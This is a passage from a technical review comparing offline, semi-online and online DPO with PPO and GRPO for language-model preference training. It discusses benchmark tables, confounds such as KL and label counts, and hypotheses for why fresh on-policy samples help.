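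The GRPO results from *GAC*, the collapse study and PACE all come from mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer, and may not transfer to preference training. A reward model's scores can become less accurate as the policy changes, while a program's checks don't. A preference run could therefore still fail because its reward model is out of date, even with fresh responses, and the boundary that Song, Xu and colleagues measured wouldn't show this.

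Other differences could make preference training less sensitive to stale samples. Li and colleagues switched off the KL penalty, which preference training normally keeps. Their one-turn task allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with a few dozen in a typical summary, so small changes in token probabilities could accumulate over many more tokens. Online DPO also has no importance ratio that could become extreme. It can still oscillate over repeated rounds if preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model, but that can happen even with entirely fresh samples.

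Xu and colleagues leave instruction-following to future work. *Asynchronous RLHF* tested it, but it predates the collapse laws and doesn't establish whether online DPO has a similar boundary. Repeating the sweep over S and learning rate with online DPO and a learned reward model would test this directly. The test would be stronger if people also judged the responses, to show when the reward model had stopped being reliable.

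## Experiments comparing offline DPO, online DPO and PPO

PPO differs from ordinary DPO in its loss, its use of a separate reward model and its sampling of new responses during training. A difference in their final scores therefore can't be attributed to any one of these. Online DPO helps to separate them because it keeps DPO's loss but changes where the responses come from.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

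Six things besides the method itself can change the result.

1. The starting model. A model that already writes good responses may learn more from its own samples than a weak one does.
2. The prompts. An online method can use prompts for which nobody has collected preference pairs.
3. The labels. Online training usually labels new responses as it goes, so it may see many times more labels than an offline run.
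4. The reward information. A reward model trained on other preference data knows things that the offline pairs don't contain.
5. Compute. This includes generating and scoring responses as well as updating the policy.
6. The KL from the reference. A policy can often raise its benchmark score by moving further from the reference. J subtracts a cost for that movement, but a win rate does not.

Some of these conflict. For example, online training needs more compute than offline training for the same number of labels and updates, because it has to generate responses. Ziegler and colleagues also found that using the same β doesn't guarantee the same KL.

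### Early results

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. For film reviews, a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could compare methods at equal KL. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL level compared. For Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, but they did not hold KL equal in that comparison.

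Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, where PPO outperformed DPO on dialogue and code generation. They also argue that the policies PPO can find are a proper subset of those DPO can find. If a policy maximises J under a reward fitted to the pairs, its implicit reward equals that reward up to a constant, so the policy also minimises the DPO loss. But the DPO loss has other minimisers. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain only a preference for A over B. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) fits this preference perfectly, but PPO can't reach it because giving C any probability would make the KL penalty infinite.

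The argument depends on the reference giving C zero probability. If the reference instead gives C a probability of one in a million and β is 0.1, a reward model that scores C about 1.5 above A leads PPO to almost the same policy, and the data don't rule out such a reward model. PPO therefore avoids these extra solutions only if the reference excludes the response or the reward model can't assign such scores. The second condition is the assumption of bounded rewards in Song and colleagues' coverage analysis.

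Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training at equal KL and tested several explanations for why online training did better. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data explained this advantage, and it persisted with other losses and larger policies. Policies trained offline were better at classifying pairs but worse at generating responses. Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy sampling itself plays a central role.

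Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that on-policy sampling matters most when the highest-reward responses lie outside the preference data. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that better preference data improved instruction-following and truthfulness by up to 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO gained up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains.

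### From offline to online in steps

Most of these studies compared only the two extremes, offline and online training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) also tested settings in between. One copy of the model generates responses while another trains on them, and the system updates the generator after every s training updates. Online DPO uses s = 1, while offline DPO never updates the generator, so every response comes from the starting model. The team calls training with intermediate values of s semi-online.

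This offline run is a stronger baseline than DPO on a public dataset, because its responses are on-policy at the start and are labelled by the same labeller as the online ones. All runs began from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair combined a random correct response with a random incorrect one. For general requests, an existing reward model scored the responses, and each pair combined the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

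The team trained separate models for the two tasks. The first two columns of results give accuracy on mathematics problems, and the last two give scores from judge models on instruction-following benchmarks.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
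| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On every benchmark, offline DPO improves on the starting model by roughly half as much as online DPO. Most of the remaining improvement doesn't require fresh samples at every update. In mathematics, refreshing the generator every 100 updates (s = 100) worked as well as refreshing it at every update, which agrees with the tolerance for stale data in *Asynchronous RLHF*. But s = 100 was unstable for general requests, a task with only 1,000 prompts, where 100 updates amounted to about three passes over the prompts.

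The mathematics comparison is confounded because offline DPO kept the original reference model, while the semi-online and online runs replaced it whenever they refreshed the generator. The gap therefore reflects a looser KL penalty as well as fresher responses. Updating the reference also seemed necessary for the online runs, because response length was more likely to collapse with a fixed reference, and reward fell when it did.

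The instruction-following comparison is cleaner because every DPO run used a β of 0.01 and kept the original reference model. The gap between offline and online training was also larger. But Lanchantin and colleagues don't report how far each policy moved in KL. Online responses also grew longer, because the reward model favours length. They chose checkpoints by length-normalised reward, and AlpacaEval's win rate corrects for length, but neither adjustment is sure to remove the whole effect.

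Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss didn't help in mathematics, because the log probability of preferred responses didn't fall much without it. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment showed that fresh pairs don't always prevent likelihood displacement, but a correct and an incorrect solution may differ more clearly than two refusals do. Next-token entropy fell sharply in all the semi-online and online mathematics runs, including GRPO, and an added entropy bonus didn't reliably prevent this. As a policy becomes less varied, its samples become more alike and comparing them provides less information.

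The results of online training also depend heavily on what the reward measures. Online DPO on general requests alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on both tasks together raised it to 57.3%.

### When another model's responses work better

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was already a capable chat model, and weaker models may have less to learn from their own responses. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, tested this with three models, using static pairs from UltraFeedback and on-policy pairs from the model being trained. Both sets used the same prompts, and the preference model PairRM labelled both.

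Each model went through two rounds of DPO, in every combination of the two sources. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Static | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Static | Static | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
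| Static | On-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy | Static | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

In the first round, Llama-3 improved by 9.5 points with on-policy pairs and 3.1 with static pairs. Zephyr, which had received only supervised fine-tuning, improved more with static pairs (12.7 points against 5.6). The order also mattered, as Zephyr did best with static pairs followed by on-policy pairs, which beat two on-policy rounds by 14 points. The changes for Phi-2 are too small to say much about.

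Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing alignment into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model has learned little about the labeller's preferences and rarely produces a good response, so it benefits from diverse responses. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already generate good responses and benefits from comparisons between high-quality ones.

To test this, the team trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which are off-policy for Zephyr but better and less diverse than the UltraFeedback responses. In the first round, these pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, almost exactly as much as its own samples did. After a round on static data, the Llama-3 pairs raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Zephyr's own samples and 3.0 for more static data.

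Llama's pairs had the same first-round disadvantage as the on-policy pairs, so being on-policy did not cause it. In the second round, Zephyr's own samples did better than Llama's only after the correction for length. The uncorrected win rates were 36.9% with Zephyr's samples and 37.0% with Llama's.

The static pairs could also have succeeded because of the quality gap within each pair. Two responses from different models often differ more in quality than two samples from one model, and Geng and colleagues found that DPO's gains grow with that gap, up to a point. The Llama experiment changes diversity, quality and probably the quality gap all at once.

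The team also proposes a test for choosing between the sources. For each prompt, PairRM compares the policy's responses with the static ones. If the policy's responses win more than half of the comparisons, the test recommends on-policy pairs. Before training, they won 62% for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, so the test chose the better source each time. (The paper's caption gives the formula for this score upside down, which would reverse the recommendations of its own algorithm.)

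The theory behind the test is weaker than the test's track record. The theory treats two distributions as matching if they rank every pair of responses the same way, even if they are as far apart as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.08, 0.02). It also assumes that candidates should come from the distribution that the preferences define, which DPO's likelihood doesn't require. This assumption resembles Liu and colleagues' claim about π*.

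The test is a rule of thumb based on whose responses the labeller prefers, and it can be wrong. After Zephyr's first on-policy round, its responses won 58% of comparisons, yet static pairs then added 8.5 points while another on-policy round added 5.5. On Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the test always selected static data, which did better, although for Pythia both sources lowered the win rate in the first round.

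These results fit the coverage argument, since pairs from stronger models can supply good responses that the policy never samples.

### Offline training on the model's own responses

Two papers from 2026 argue that it is enough to sample the model's own responses once, before DPO begins.

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) applied the method to several languages. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages and generated 64 responses per prompt from each of two instruction-tuned models, EuroLLM-9B and the 3-billion-parameter aya-3B. They scored the responses with a reward model trained on English preferences and used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one. For the rejected response, they chose the one scoring closest to two standard deviations below the mean, so that it was clearly worse without being an extreme failure.

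On tests of reading, knowledge and reasoning, DPO changed EuroLLM's average score in each language by between −1.3 and +3.6 points. For aya-3B, the changes were between −0.5 and +0.6 points. (The paper's text reports gains in 11 of 14 settings, but its table shows seven.) Supervised fine-tuning on the translated data lowered scores by up to 11.3 points.

Open-ended writing improved more clearly. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, the tuned EuroLLM beat the original in 53.8% to 58.4% of comparisons, depending on the language, and the tuned aya-3B won 55.5% to 66.3%. With a different judge, the range for aya-3B fell to between 47.4% and 54.9%, so its gains are less certain. Sampling aya-3B at a low temperature of 0.1 may have limited what it could learn, because most of its 64 responses to each prompt would have been nearly the same.

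Zhang and colleagues also swapped in responses from outside the policy, which reduced the benefit. They conclude that whether responses come from the policy matters more than the quality of the model that wrote them. Both of their models had already been through post-training, which may explain the apparent conflict with the Zephyr result. On-policy pairs also worked better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another post-trained model.

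Their other finding, that online preference optimisation did not improve on the offline version, is harder to reconcile with the results of Lanchantin and colleagues. One plausible reason is that the policy changed less during training. In a single language, one pass over 20,000 prompts in batches of 64 takes about 310 updates, and the team trained only a small adapter with a β of 0.1. Lanchantin and colleagues made up to 1,500 updates with a β of 0.01 for general requests. If a policy stays close to the starting model, samples from that model remain nearly on-policy, and replacing them with fresh ones makes little difference.

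#### Research agents

One argument for offline training is that it costs less when each response requires many web searches. *OffSeeker* estimates that 50 GRPO updates cost about $350 in search fees, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes. It lists the cost of its own offline training as zero.

That zero leaves out the searches needed to create the preference data. Each task contributed at most four pairs, built from four attempts, so 21,000 pairs required at least 21,000 attempts. The paper prices other systems by assuming 15 searches per attempt at $1 per thousand searches. Under the same assumptions, these attempts would cost about $315. An advantage of offline training is that other teams can reuse the dataset without paying again.

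The agent, which is based on Qwen3-8B, gained between 1.0 and 3.9 points from DPO on six benchmarks. Most of its ability was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Its final scores match or beat those of some much larger agents trained by online reinforcement learning. But the online-trained agents in the comparison had different base models, training tasks and search tools, and most of their scores come from other reports. WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, scored higher on three of the six benchmarks.

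Comparing each agent with its own fine-tuned version is a fairer use of the same results. The table shows how many points each agent gained from the final stage on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and on the Chinese and English versions of BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online.

| Agent | Final stage | GAIA | BrowseComp, Chinese | BrowseComp, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
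| OffSeeker-8B | Offline DPO | +3.9 | +2.4 | +2.2 |
| DeepDive-9B | Online RL | – | −0.6 | +0.7 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | Online RL | +8.1 | +15.8 | +10.9 |

Online reinforcement learning produced both the largest and the smallest gains, so the method alone doesn't determine the result. *OffSeeker* shows that offline training can produce a useful agent, but it doesn't include a matched online run of the same model for comparison.

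### Is judging a response easier than producing one?

The equivalence result of Swamy and colleagues shows that sampling from the policy adds no information about human preferences, so if online training does help, the reason is not obvious.

The team tested for the advantage under conditions close to the theorem's. They used Pythia models and TL;DR summaries, and trained the reward model and the DPO policy from the same checkpoint on the same pairs. In each online round, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. The loss, hyperparameters and number of updates matched those of the offline run.

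GPT-4o still preferred the summaries from online DPO across three seeds. An online round also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and improved it more than a second offline pass did. The win-rate gap stayed at about 10 to 12 points as the amount of preference data varied.

This design holds the starting model, the human labels and the number of updates constant, but not the compute used to generate summaries. KL is harder to compare because each online round used the policy that generated its data as the reference. To check that online DPO wasn't merely drifting further, the team scored policies on how well they fitted the preference data, minus a reverse KL penalty estimated from new samples, and online training still scored higher.

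The separate reward model predicted held-out preferences better than a reward made from the sum of a policy's token log probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward, which also involves the reference policy, did worst. The order was the same when the team used each reward to pick the best of several new summaries. The difference was already present on familiar responses, so better generalisation to unfamiliar ones can't be the whole explanation.

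Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. They illustrate this with a maze. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but producing one requires choosing the right turn at every point. A language model faces a similar problem at each token, as the earlier two-token example showed.

On this account, the reward model first finds a simple rule that fits the pairs. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas DPO searches all policies and needs more data to find a good one. This is compatible with the equivalence theorem, which covers the rewards each method can represent but not how much data a network needs to learn them. Shi and colleagues' result on sparse rewards is a case where a separate reward model needs fewer comparisons than DPO.

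The team also proves that, if the policy class can represent the required optimum, RLHF with a simple reward model gives the same policy as maximum likelihood restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction on DPO directly.

The hypothesis makes several predictions, which the team tested on summarisation.

| Prediction | Result |
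| --- | --- |
| A reward model much smaller than the policy should be good enough | It picked summaries nearly as well as one of the same size, and a larger one did no better |
| Online training should stop helping if responses are very short | With two-word summaries, it gained about 1 point at most |
| Online training should stop helping if judging is as hard as writing | When the reward was word overlap with a human-written summary, it gained nothing |
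| The advantage should disappear with unlimited data | It stayed roughly constant over the amounts of data available |

The overlap measure in the third row is ROUGE-L. Under this measure, judging a response is no easier than writing one, because anyone who knows the human-written summary well enough to judge a response could copy it. An extra offline pass still raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its maximum.

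Coverage could explain the two-word result equally well. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers more of what the policy might write. One would also expect the ROUGE-L result from any inaccurate reward model, since the model isn't given the human-written summary for a new prompt. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the dataset is far too small for the gap to close, which is possible but leaves the last prediction untested.

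The hypothesis also implies that online training should help more on tasks that need longer planning. WebSailor-v2's large gains from reinforcement learning would fit this, but DeepDive's would not. In mathematics, where a program can judge answers very easily, Lanchantin and colleagues found an online advantage. It was no larger than the one for general requests, though the two are hard to compare because the benchmarks use different scales. On TL;DR, the hypothesis has more direct support than its rivals, but for other tasks it is still one of several possible explanations.

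### Fresh samples, extra labels and the PPO algorithm

An experiment with a deliberately narrow dataset helps to separate the effect of fresh samples from that of the reward model's labels. Swamy and colleagues replaced the human comparisons with pairs sampled from the fine-tuned model and labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO from that model then did about as well as offline DPO, because it only relabelled the same kind of samples with a reward model. Sampling from the DPO-trained policy and running another round still improved it. Under these conditions, the gain came from sampling the updated policy, and the reward model's labels alone added little.

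The team nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO by also generating and labelling summaries for the fine-tuning prompts, but this didn't change the win rate much either. However, all of those labels came from a reward model trained on the original pairs, so they contained no new information about human preferences.

New labels from an outside source can add such information. In the instruction-following experiment of Lanchantin and colleagues, 1,500 updates on batches of 32 prompts produce 48,000 pairs, while a fixed dataset with one pair for each of the 1,000 prompts would have only 1,000. Part of the large online advantage could therefore come from having more labels. Sun and colleagues control for this better by using the same prompts and labeller for both sources of responses in each round, and on-policy pairs still improved Llama-3 three times as much as pairs from the other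 source.

Tang and colleagues recorded the labelled responses from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This did not perform as well as the online run, even though the data was the same. The benefit of fresh samples therefore depends partly on using them while they still reflect the current policy.

The choice of algorithm seems to matter less once both methods have fresh samples. Lanchantin and colleagues provide the closest recent comparison, between online DPO and GRPO, a close relative of PPO. Online DPO led by 0.6 points on Math500 and 7.9 on AlpacaEval, while GRPO led by 3.9 on Arena-Hard. Reducing GRPO's group from eight responses to four lowered its Math500 score by 2.4 points, more than the gap between the two algorithms on that benchmark. Training DPO on every pairing of correct and incorrect responses, or adding the GRPO loss to it, made no substantial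 difference.

Even this comparison is imperfect, because GRPO used a β of 0.001, compared with 0.1 for DPO in mathematics and 0.01 for general requests, and trained on all the responses in a group instead of two. The early studies mostly compared PPO with offline DPO. The 2.5% advantage that Ivison and colleagues measured in mathematics therefore combines the effect of PPO's algorithm with that of fresh samples.
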